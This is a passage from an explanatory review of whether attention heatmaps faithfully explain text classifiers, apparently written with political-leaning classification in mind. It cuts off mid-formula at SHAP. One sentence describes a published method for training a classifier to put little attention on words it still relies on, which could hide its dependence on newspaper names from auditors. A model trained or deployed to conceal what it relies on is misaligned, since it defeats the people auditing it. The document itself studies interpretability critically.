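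Common words also had much shorter vectors than rare ones, whereas the attention weights had little to do with word frequency. A map of weights alone will therefore tend to overstate the importance of common words relative to rarer ones such as "immigration".

Multiplying the attention weight by the vector's length is a clear improvement, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions cancel out, though each would count as a large contribution. In the last layer, a long vector that raises the scores for "left", "center" and "right" by the same amount leaves all three probabilities unchanged. The length measures how much a token changes another token's vector at one head, not how much it changes the label.

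### What the position of "tax" contains by layer 12

Each layer mixes more information from other tokens into the vector at the position of "tax". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how quickly the original word's share falls. They calculated how strongly small changes in each input token affect the vector at each position, then divided the effect of the position's own token by the total across all input tokens. They used 408 examples of 26 to 92 tokens.

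The median share fell to 30.6% after BERT's first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. When the classification token has a large attention weight on the position of "tax" in layer 12, that weight applies to a vector for which the word itself accounts for perhaps an eighth of the total response.

Even in the last two layers, though, a position's own token was the largest single contributor to its vector in about 70% of cases. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time, using a simple learned transformation and picking the closest match in the same text. It is therefore reasonable to label the column "tax" to identify the position, but wrong to treat all the weight in that column as weight on the word.

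Much of the information added to a word's vector comes from nearby words, so the vector at "tax" could differ depending on whether it follows "cut" or "raise", even if the attention heatmap looked the same.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the original words with a method called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, giving one table of weights W. Because a layer adds its result to the vector that went in, rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes from the old vector at the same position and half from attention:

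A = 0.5W + 0.5I

I is a table in which every token gives all its weight to itself. Multiplying the adjusted tables from all the layers together gives each input word a share of the final vector.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "tax relief". In the first layer, "tax" gives 0.9 of its attention to "relief" and 0.1 to itself, which become 0.45 and 0.55 after adjustment. The other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.8 to "tax", 0.1 to "relief" and 0.1 to itself, which become 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. Rollout gives "tax" 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. It gives "relief" 0.05 directly and 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 through the position of "tax", for a total of 0.23. The classification token's raw weight on "tax" is eight times its weight on "relief", but after rollout "tax" has slightly less than "relief".

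Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the classification token's raw attention weights and 0.71 with its rollout scores.

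The improvement almost vanished on a task closer to political classification. In a smaller relative of BERT that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the weights correlated only weakly with gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's vector. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.13 for rollout, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 on the verb task. Gradients are an imperfect standard, and the test used only 100 reviews, but the result gives little reason to trust rollout on a political classifier.

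Rollout's assumptions may explain some of this. It always gives the old vector and the attention output equal weight, even if a head adds only a very short vector. It also ignores the small network that transforms each vector after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how information could spread through attention, not of how the vectors actually change.

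Rollout also produces the same map for every label, with no negative values, so it can't show that "tax" raised the score for "right" while "union" lowered it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposes combining attention with gradients to produce a separate map for each label.

### Why weight collects on separators and first tokens

An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of the attention despite carrying little content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and found reports of sinks in BERT, RoBERTa, large language models and image models. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports that BERT's attention heads concentrate on the classification token in the early layers and on the separator in the middle layers. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token. Barbero,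 Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this token received almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt in Meta's Llama 405B.

The most common explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. The head can still output almost nothing by putting most of the weight on a token with a very short vector. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) proposes this explanation for BERT's heavy attention to separators, full stops and commas, and the cancellation that Kobayashi and colleagues measured fits it well.

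*What Does BERT Look At?* describes a head that works this way. In this head, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words that aren't nouns attend mostly to the separator. The separator in such heads gives more than 90% of its own attention to separators, so it could collect very little from the text. This counts against another explanation the paper considers, that the separator collects a summary of the text for other heads to use.

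*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks make a sink unavoidable. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, it would have to shrink their vectors to almost nothing, and it could then no longer output their average at the trigger. A one-layer softmax model that performs the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its weight on the opening token at every position except the trigger. Ran-Milo also showed that a model whose weights need not sum to 1 can do the task without a sink. The theorem covers models in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens, unlike in BERT, but BERT's attention weights must also sum to 1.

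Not every sink is inactive. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short vectors from others whose vectors have a normal length and spread the same information to many positions. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sink vectors tend to point against those of content words and so suppress part of what those words add. In its experiments, shortening the sink vectors made the models worse at predicting text, which suggests that the sinks were doing something. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models. There is good evidence that the separator in BERT is inactive, but it may not apply to sinks in other models.

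An inactive head can also produce a convincing map of political words. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.95 on the separator, 0.04 on "tax" and 0.01 on all the other words together. If the map leaves out the separator and rescales the rest, the weight on "tax" becomes 0.80. The word would then have the same shade as in the map of an active head that puts 0.80 on "tax" and 0.20 on the other words. If the word's vector has length 1 in both heads, "tax" contributes 0.04 in the first and 0.80 in the second, a twentyfold difference that the maps don't show.

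A sink may have affected one display of a news classifier's attention. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) presents a visualization tool and applies it to a BERT model that sorts BBC news into five topics, including politics. For a politics segment, the tool highlighted plausible words such as "servants", from "civil servants". But in most of the documents it also highlighted the first token. Škrlj and colleagues suggest that this comes from BERT's pretraining or that the first word carries a lot of meaning. A sink could also explain it, but this is hard to tell because the display shows only the weight that each token gives to itself.

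### Different weights with the same output

An attention head can produce the same output from different weights. Suppose each token's vector is a single number: 1 for "tax", 2 for "relief" and 3 for "now". Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2, which is also 2. "Relief" would be the darkest word in a heatmap of the first weights and the lightest in a heatmap of the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number in both cases.

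Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can produce the same output in any head if the text is long enough. In BERT, the vectors that a head combines have only 64 independent dimensions. With more than 65 tokens, there are more weights to choose than conditions to satisfy, even after requiring the weights to be positive and sum to 1, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. For a text of 512 tokens, there are at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent ways to shift one token's row of weights without affecting the label.

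The problem therefore affects long news articles much more than short posts. Many tweets in the German party study would have been too short to be affected, but articles like those used to test POLITICS generally would be.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, leaving what they call effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and become less similar as texts get longer. The peak of attention to the separator in the middle layers disappears in effective attention. However, effective attention is awkward to display because its values can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) confirms that, for fairly long texts, part of the weights has no effect on the output, and proposes an alternative to effective attention that keeps the weights positive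 and summing to 1.

The proof shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the model could have produced them. A head calculates its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) makes this objection and finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the keys. A trained classifier also produces only one set of weights for a given text, so the heatmap is not arbitrary. In practice, the proof shows only that part of a long article's heatmap may have no effect on the label, and that the heatmap doesn't indicate which part. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model could have reached the same labels with very different weights.

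### When attention does find the predictive words

However, *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simple attention classifier learns to put its highest weights on the tokens that best predict the label.

Their classifier has one layer and two labels, which could be "left" and "right". Every word in the vocabulary has a vector E, the classification token has a vector p, and a fixed vector v turns the result into a score. For a text of T tokens, the score is

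f = Σᵢ qᵢ (Eᵢ · v), with qᵢ = exp(p · Eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(p · Eⱼ)

The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products. The attention weight qᵢ is large when a word's vector points in a similar direction to p. The sign of Eᵢ · v determines whether the word pushes the score toward "right" (positive) or "left" (negative).

Wu and colleagues measure how strongly a word predicts the label by its average signed frequency, which is the number of times it occurs in "right" texts minus the number of times it occurs in "left" texts, divided by the total number of tokens in the data. The word vectors start out random, and the first training step moves each one along v by an amount proportional to the word's average signed frequency, apart from a small error. A word that is more common in "right" texts therefore begins to push the score toward "right".

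The main theorem makes the stricter assumption that every text contains exactly one token that occurs only under that text's label, and that all its other tokens are equally common under both labels. Wu and colleagues hold the word vectors fixed after the first step and train only p. They prove that p grows without limit, which makes the weights increasingly concentrated. If the direction of p also converges, the label-specific tokens end up with the highest weight, with high probability over the random starting vectors. Some neutral tokens may tie with them, but not all can, and a further condition on the data rules out ties.

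Real political texts don't meet these assumptions, since words like "tax" occur on both sides in unequal numbers. Even for two texts of two tokens each, the theorem also requires vectors of more than 10⁴⁴ numbers, compared with 768 in the smaller BERT. The proof therefore doesn't cover vectors of realistic length, though the effect may still occur with them.

The experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect occurs in practice. Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, this time adjusting all its parameters. Words that occurred mostly under one label generally had higher attention scores than words common under both. A two-layer version showed a similar pattern. But before training, the researchers had removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", and these are among the tokens whose weights are most misleading in BERT.

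This result is compatible with the problems in BERT because it comes from a much simpler classifier. In the one-layer version, each position represents only its own word, with no information mixed in from other words. This version also has only one head, whose weights feed directly into the score. Training increases both a predictive word's weight and its effect on the score, so words with large weights tend to have large effects. A BERT classifier has 144 heads, and the output of most of them goes through many further calculations before the model produces a label.

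Even where attention works as the theorem describes, the words that receive high attention are those that predict the label in the training data. Suppose a dataset contains 100 "right" texts and 100 "left" texts of 10 tokens each, or 2,000 tokens. "Tax" occurs 60 times in the "right" texts and 20 times in the "left" ones, so its signed frequency is (60 − 20)/2,000 = 0.02. All the "right" texts come from one newspaper and contain its name, "Herald", once each. The signed frequency of "Herald" is 100/2,000 = 0.05, so the first training step moves its vector two and a half times as far as that of "tax". High attention to "Herald" would identify the best cue in the data, but the classifier could still have learned nothing about economic policy.

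Party names, hashtags and stock phrases that only one newspaper uses can play the same role. The German hashtag "darumgrün" comes close to the theorem's ideal token. A newspaper's name would at least look suspicious in a heatmap, unlike "taxpayer" in the Canadian study.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only how often tokens occur, not how they relate to each other. An economic position depends on those relations. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the early layers of deeper models learn relations between tokens and that later layers classify texts by how often the resulting combinations occur. Such a model could distinguish "cut taxes" from "raise taxes", but it could also learn "tax relief" as one party's slogan.

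## Experiments that change the attention weights

In 2019, several groups of researchers changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured what happened to the output. They drew conflicting conclusions, which researchers still debate. Most of the early experiments used older recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers like BERT. None of the classifiers predicted political leaning, although some sorted news by topic.

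### Comparing attention with other measures of influence

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, words with large weights should also rank highly on other measures of influence, and moving the weight to different words should change the output.

Their main classifier was a recurrent network that processed each text in both directions, so every word's vector could contain information from the whole text. They trained it on English texts including film reviews, news articles and hospital notes.

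They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and 0.37 means agreement on roughly two pairs in three.

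| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, model without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |

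The ranges cover the average τ for each of the two labels. In the recurrent network, attention agreed only modestly with either measure, and hardly at all for the sports posts. It agreed much more closely in a simpler model where each word's vector depends only on that word. Jain and Wallace suspect that the weak agreement comes from how the recurrent network mixes information between words.

Words that don't matter could also have lowered τ. Suppose that 9 of the 179 words in an average IMDB review influence the label. About 90% of word pairs then consist of two unimportant words, whose order is arbitrary. Attention could rank the nine important words perfectly and still have a τ of only about 0.1. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. The τ between those two measures was generally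 higher than the τ between attention and either one, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still match the other measures for the top few words.

Agreement may also not be the right test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. If the methods disagree that much, a low τ can't show which of them is wrong.

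### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

Jain and Wallace avoided this problem in their other experiments by measuring the output directly. For each text, they kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received most of the weight.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For a classifier with two labels, the search amounts to

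maximize JSD(α, α̂) while keeping |ŷ(α) − ŷ(α̂)| ≤ 0.01

where α̂ stands for the original weights, α for the new ones, and ŷ for the probability of one label. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For example, changing the weights of "tax", "relief" and "now" from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gives a JSD of 0.31.

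For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. With the new weights, which emphasized "was", the probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that it would be misleading to conclude from a heatmap of the original weights that "waste" was responsible for the label.

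Hospital notes that the classifier labeled as indicating diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and very different weights that preserved the output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words almost always indicate diabetes, so the classifier depends on them.

### Erasing the largest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero instead of moving them. After each removal, they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 and checked whether the label changed. This test is more lenient than Jain and Wallace's because it requires only that the weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer, even if those vectors no longer correspond neatly to single words.

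Serrano and Smith used four datasets: questions sorted into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted into five or ten ratings. Some of their classifiers had one layer of attention over all the words. Others weighted the words in each sentence and then the sentences, much like the news classifier of Kulkarni and colleagues. For these, Serrano and Smith changed only the sentence weights.

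In the recurrent version of the two-level classifier, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it changed the label in only about 9% to 14% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the texts typically had ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence for a label often appears in several sentences, any of which is enough. If that also happens in political news, the most darkly shaded sentence in one of Kulkarni and colleagues' articles could be relevant even if removing it didn't change the label.

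Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the label changed. They compared four orders of removal: by attention weight, at random, by gradient, and by the gradient multiplied by the weight. The gradient estimates how strongly the classifier's confidence in its chosen label depends on each attention weight. If a ranking reflects importance, few removals should be enough to change the label.

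Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the label sooner than removing them at random, but removing them in order of gradient was generally faster. Serrano and Smith tested 16 models that mixed information between neighboring words or sentences before the attention layer. In every model, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In ten of the models, the gradient order was faster on more than half of the texts.

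Even with the better orders, recurrent models with attention over single words frequently kept the same label until most of the words had been removed. The label changed much earlier in models that mixed information only between nearby words, and earlier still in models without any mixing, where ordering by attention worked about as well as ordering by gradients, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's proposed explanation. A recurrent network can apparently spread the evidence from a few words across the vectors of many others, so removing the vector at the position of "tax" may leave much of the information about "tax" in place.

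Some researchers have tried to fix this by changing how the network learns. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds a training objective that ties each vector in a recurrent network more closely to its own word. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds information about the task to the attention weights, and applies this to several kinds of network. If these methods work, they make attention a better guide in new classifiers, but they don't help interpret a classifier already trained in the usual way.

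### Could a trained model have used the other weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the low correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without changing the rest of the classifier. A real classifier computes the weights for all texts with the same trained attention layer, and the other layers adapt to that layer during training. An average film review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and only one output number has to stay the same, so unsurprisingly some other set of weights gives the same result. Jain and Wallace had admitted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found.

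Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, which is reasonable if the aim is a plausible account of the label. But they agreed that if one model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, the weights don't reveal how it gets from input to output. So they designed four tests of how much a trained model's weights can vary without changing its predictions, using the same kind of recurrent classifier and most of the same datasets.

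Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers with equal weights for all words instead of learned weights. If this makes no difference, the classifier doesn't need attention, and we can't learn much by shuffling its weights. It made little difference for the news articles and sports posts, where F1 fell from 96.4 to 96.0 and from 94.2 to 93.4. Wiegreffe and Pinter remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets.

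Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary by chance by training eight copies of each classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. The copies produced fairly similar weights on short sentences from film reviews, but considerably different weights on hospital notes for patients without diabetes. This variation makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those notes less remarkable. It also means that two heatmaps of the same note could highlight different words merely because training started from different random numbers.

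The most direct test was to train a rival model that imitates the original's outputs while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The subscript a marks the rival model and b the original. TVD is the difference between their output probabilities, and KL is another measure of how much their weights differ. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights different. Because the rival has one attention layer for the whole dataset, training can't set its weights for each text separately.

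This restriction made different weights harder to find, but not always by much. On IMDB reviews, one alternative model's attention weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score was 90.5 against the original's 90.2. On the diabetes notes, an alternative with a JSD of 0.409 matched the original's F1 of 77.5, but one with a JSD of 0.646 scored only 69.0. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention, but they confirm that trained models with quite different weights can exist. The IMDB result supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests.

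The remaining test used the weights from one model to guide a second, simpler one. The simpler model processed each word without information from its neighbors and combined the words using weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied. They reasoned that weights which identify important words should help such a model. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the original recurrent network.

| Dataset | Original network | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own learned weights | Simple model, original network's weights | Simple model, rival's weights |
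|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 40.4 | 69.9 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| Type of anemia | 93.8 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Film-review sentences | 83.1 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 59.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.2 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 70.0 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the original network's weights than with the weights it learned for itself. It performed poorly with the rival's weights except on the anemia dataset, where Wiegreffe and Pinter note that those weights had stayed closer to the original's. This is good evidence that ordinary training tends to put attention on words that predict the label, as one would expect from Wu and colleagues' theorem.

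An attention heatmap is weaker evidence that the network relied on the highlighted words. The alternative IMDB classifier labeled reviews about as well as the original, although its attention fell on words that were poor predictors of the label. The vectors at those positions presumably contained evidence from elsewhere in the review. Two classifiers can therefore perform equally well while one produces a sensible heatmap and the other a misleading one.

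A developer could deliberately train a classifier to have misleading attention weights. Bastings and Filippova describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that trains a model to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them. A developer could use it to hide a political classifier's dependence on newspaper names from anyone who checked only the heatmaps.

### The case for using other methods instead

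Bastings and Filippova considered the dispute somewhat beside the point. They observed that people who highlight attention usually want to show a model's developer which words mattered most for a prediction. Attribution methods are designed for this purpose, and they typically follow the computation from the input words to the output. Researchers had even been judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, so Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers didn't use gradients in the first place.

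Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention weights to gradients. Attention weights are available as soon as the model has processed a text, but computing a gradient takes only one more backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova still see value in studying what attention heads do, and they accept that attention might be a useful explanation for other people or purposes.

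Their argument shows that attribution methods are designed for the right question, but not that the results are correct. They don't endorse a particular method, and the choice matters because Neely and colleagues found that the methods disagree. They also acknowledge that removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the text is strange, even if the word was unimportant. Serrano and Smith's erasures have a similar weakness, since the rescaled weights can produce combinations that the network never encountered in training.

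### From recurrent networks to transformers

The early results might reflect the tasks more than attention itself. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared recurrent models that label a single text with models that compare two texts or translate one. When they trained and tested the models with equal attention weights, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on IMDB reviews. It fell by 41.8 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 75.7% to about the level of random guessing among three labels.

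Vashishth and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models calculate their weights. In the single-text models, a word's weight depends only on its own vector and on fixed numbers from training, so attention scales each word's contribution up or down. In the two-text models, the weight also depends on the other text, and attention has to find the parts relevant to that text. The researchers conclude that attention weights in single-text recurrent models don't provide a reason for the prediction.

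In one test, human judges saw the three words with the largest attention weights in film reviews and decided whether they were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the judges found the words relevant in 84% of reviews, and the model labeled 91% of reviews correctly. With shuffled weights, they found the words relevant in only 12%, but the model still labeled 84% correctly. The model could evidently classify most reviews correctly without giving the largest weights to relevant words.

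Unlike the recurrent classifiers, BERT lost substantial accuracy even on single texts when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more of its layers. In a transformer, each token's weights also depend on the other tokens, so attention plays a larger role than in the recurrent classifiers. Political classifiers based on BERT therefore probably do depend on their attention weights.

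If shuffling the attention weights damages a classifier's performance, the weights matter as a whole, but a heatmap of them may still not identify the most influential words. Shuffling would move weight from separator tokens, which have very short vectors, to ordinary words with longer ones, and this could pass a lot of irrelevant information to the later layers. A more informative experiment would move attention toward particular tokens and check whether they gain influence.

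In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in four models that generate text: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2 with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model keep track of earlier words. In every head and layer, they added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of these tokens before softmax. The largest bonus, 2.0, raised average attention to them by 16% to 24%.

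The extra attention brought little benefit. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA did not retain context significantly better at any distance. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens, which Dangal and Shakya treat as a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA worsened by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs. Adding commas between clauses, however, reduced the loss of context in GPT-2 and OPT. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive.

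Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, not at the longer distances where the bonus failed to help. The rise is also oddly small. A bonus of 2.0 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before softmax rescales it, so if the other scores had stayed the same, a rise of only 16% to 24% would mean that these tokens already held roughly four fifths of the attention. The paper reports its results as changes in "degradation", which it defines for attention but also uses for predictions, so it is hard to tell exactly what behavior the test measured.

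Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at recalling facts. Each model had to pick out the right name from four invented facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. LLaMA's attention had fallen further (by 89.7%, compared with 81.7% for OPT), so the model with the steeper fall did worse, as expected, although Dangal and Shakya present this result as the opposite of what was expected. Better evidence for their view is that both models recalled more at longer distances, where their attention was lower. However, the facts were also further apart from each other at those distances, which complicates the comparison.

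*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller study with a similar result, compared several kinds of text inserted into a language model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behavior, while the only kind that had an effect received less. Attention followed how surprising the inserted words were. The comparison covers only 36 matched cases. Neither study tested a classifier, but both give reason to doubt that the problem disappears in transformers.

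### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging all the heads may simply discard the useful information. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how doubts about attention maps led researchers to alter or remove whole heads and observe the results. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used a related idea to turn attention weights into attribution scores. Their method, AT2, calculates the score of each input token i as

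scoreᵢ = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(i)

where aₗₕ(i) is the average attention that the tokens of the model's answer give to token i at head h of layer l. The coefficient θₗₕ states how far to rely on that head, and the sum runs over all the heads.

In an invented example with two attention heads, the first gives "immigration" a weight of 0.6 and "the" a weight of 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average ranks "the" higher, at 0.40 compared with 0.35 for "immigration". If the first head has a coefficient of 0.9 and the second 0.1, "immigration" scores 0.55 and "the" scores 0.16.

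Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from experiments. For each of 2,000 example texts, they ran the model 32 times with a random half of the tokens hidden each time, and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. These runs, about 64,000 in total, are done only once. The method can then score a new text from its attention weights alone.

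In tests on three language models, AT2's scores predicted the effect of hiding parts of new texts consistently better than a simple gradient method or the plain average of all heads. The plain average did especially badly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the hiding experiments for each new text, and used much less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, using the attention weights of every head to predict the effect of hiding a region.

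This partly answers Bastings and Filippova. Attention weights can contain enough information to identify influential words, and reading them can take less computation than calculating a gradient. But AT2 needs thousands of removal experiments to learn which heads to use, so its results don't justify relying on an ordinary attention heatmap. A developer could probably train AT2 on a political classifier by having it predict changes in the label's probability, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it only on models that generate text.

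In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) also trained a model to interpret attention patterns, but this one predicts whether a person would mark a token as a reason for the label. The model, ExpNet, is a small neural network that receives 24 attention weights for each token from BERT's last layer. Twelve are the weights from the classification token to that token, one for each head, and the other 12 are the weights in the opposite direction.

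The training data came from tasks on hate speech, film reviews and grammar. People had marked the important words in the hate-speech data, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked most of the rest. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it against human markings on the third. On hate speech, ExpNet reached an F1 of 47.3, compared with 39.6 for the best existing method and 36.2 for raw attention. On film reviews, it reached 39.8, compared with 35.0 for the best existing methods.

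On the grammar task, ExpNet's advantage over marking words at random was barely larger than the margin of error. ExpNet scored 46.8, with a margin of error of 7.9 points, and random marking scored 38.7. Mihaila reports a 31% improvement over the best existing method in the comparison, but that method scored 35.6, which is lower than random marking.

More importantly, these scores measure whether explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful. Mihaila never tested whether BERT's output depended on the words that ExpNet selected. Mihaila defends this choice partly because deleting words creates unnatural texts, and argues that agreement with people is a more principled standard where human understanding matters most. But that standard could be misleading when the goal is to find out what a classifier has learned. If annotators mark arguments about taxes and leave the name of the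 newspaper unmarked, ExpNet scores higher for doing the same, even when the classifier relied on the name.

### A newspaper's name would pass these tests

The experiments settle only the fairly narrow question of how well attention weights indicate influence on the label. In recurrent classifiers, a large attention weight indicates influence better than chance, but often less well than a gradient does. For many texts, quite different weights would have led to the same label. In transformers, a plain average over heads can be badly wrong, but a combination of heads checked against removal experiments can work well.

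The faithfulness tests all measure whether the output depends on a word or its weight, but they don't show what the word stood for. A classifier that relied almost entirely on "Herald", the newspaper's name in the earlier invented dataset, could pass all of them. Deleting the name would change the output sharply, and erasing its weight could change the label immediately. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones would probably lower the accuracy, and the learned weights would be an excellent guide for a simpler model.

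The results on the diabetes notes suggest that this is a real possibility. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention was most trustworthy there when a few words were enough to predict the label. In a hospital note, such a word may be the name of a drug, which is good evidence of the disease, but in a political text it is more likely to be a campaign hashtag or the name of a newspaper. An argument for lower taxes is usually spread over several sentences, and when evidence was spread out like this, Serrano and Smith could often remove the most heavily weighted parts without changing the predicted label.

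## Attribution methods compared with attention

Attribution methods, which score words by their effect on the label, can lead to very different conclusions about a classifier than attention does. Two 2025 studies examined the same pair of news-bias classifiers, and their findings about which one overreacts to single words were nearly opposite. One study used attention, and the other used SHAP, an attribution method.

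### How four methods score a word

Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient for each number in a word's vector by the number itself and adds up the products:

score(i) = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector of word i, and ∇ᵢf is the gradient of the output f with respect to that vector. The method can fail when the classifier is already certain. Suppose a word's vector is the single number 4, and the output equals that number up to a maximum of 1. Changing the 4 slightly leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and the score are both 0, even though removing the word would lower the output to 0.

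Integrated gradients avoids this by moving from a blank baseline b to the real text x in small steps and averaging the gradients along the way:

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∇ᵢf between b and x)

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 0.25, so the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

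LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words hidden or deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a score for each word so that adding up the scores of the words still present predicts the classifier's output. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text of n words, the score of word i is

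φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

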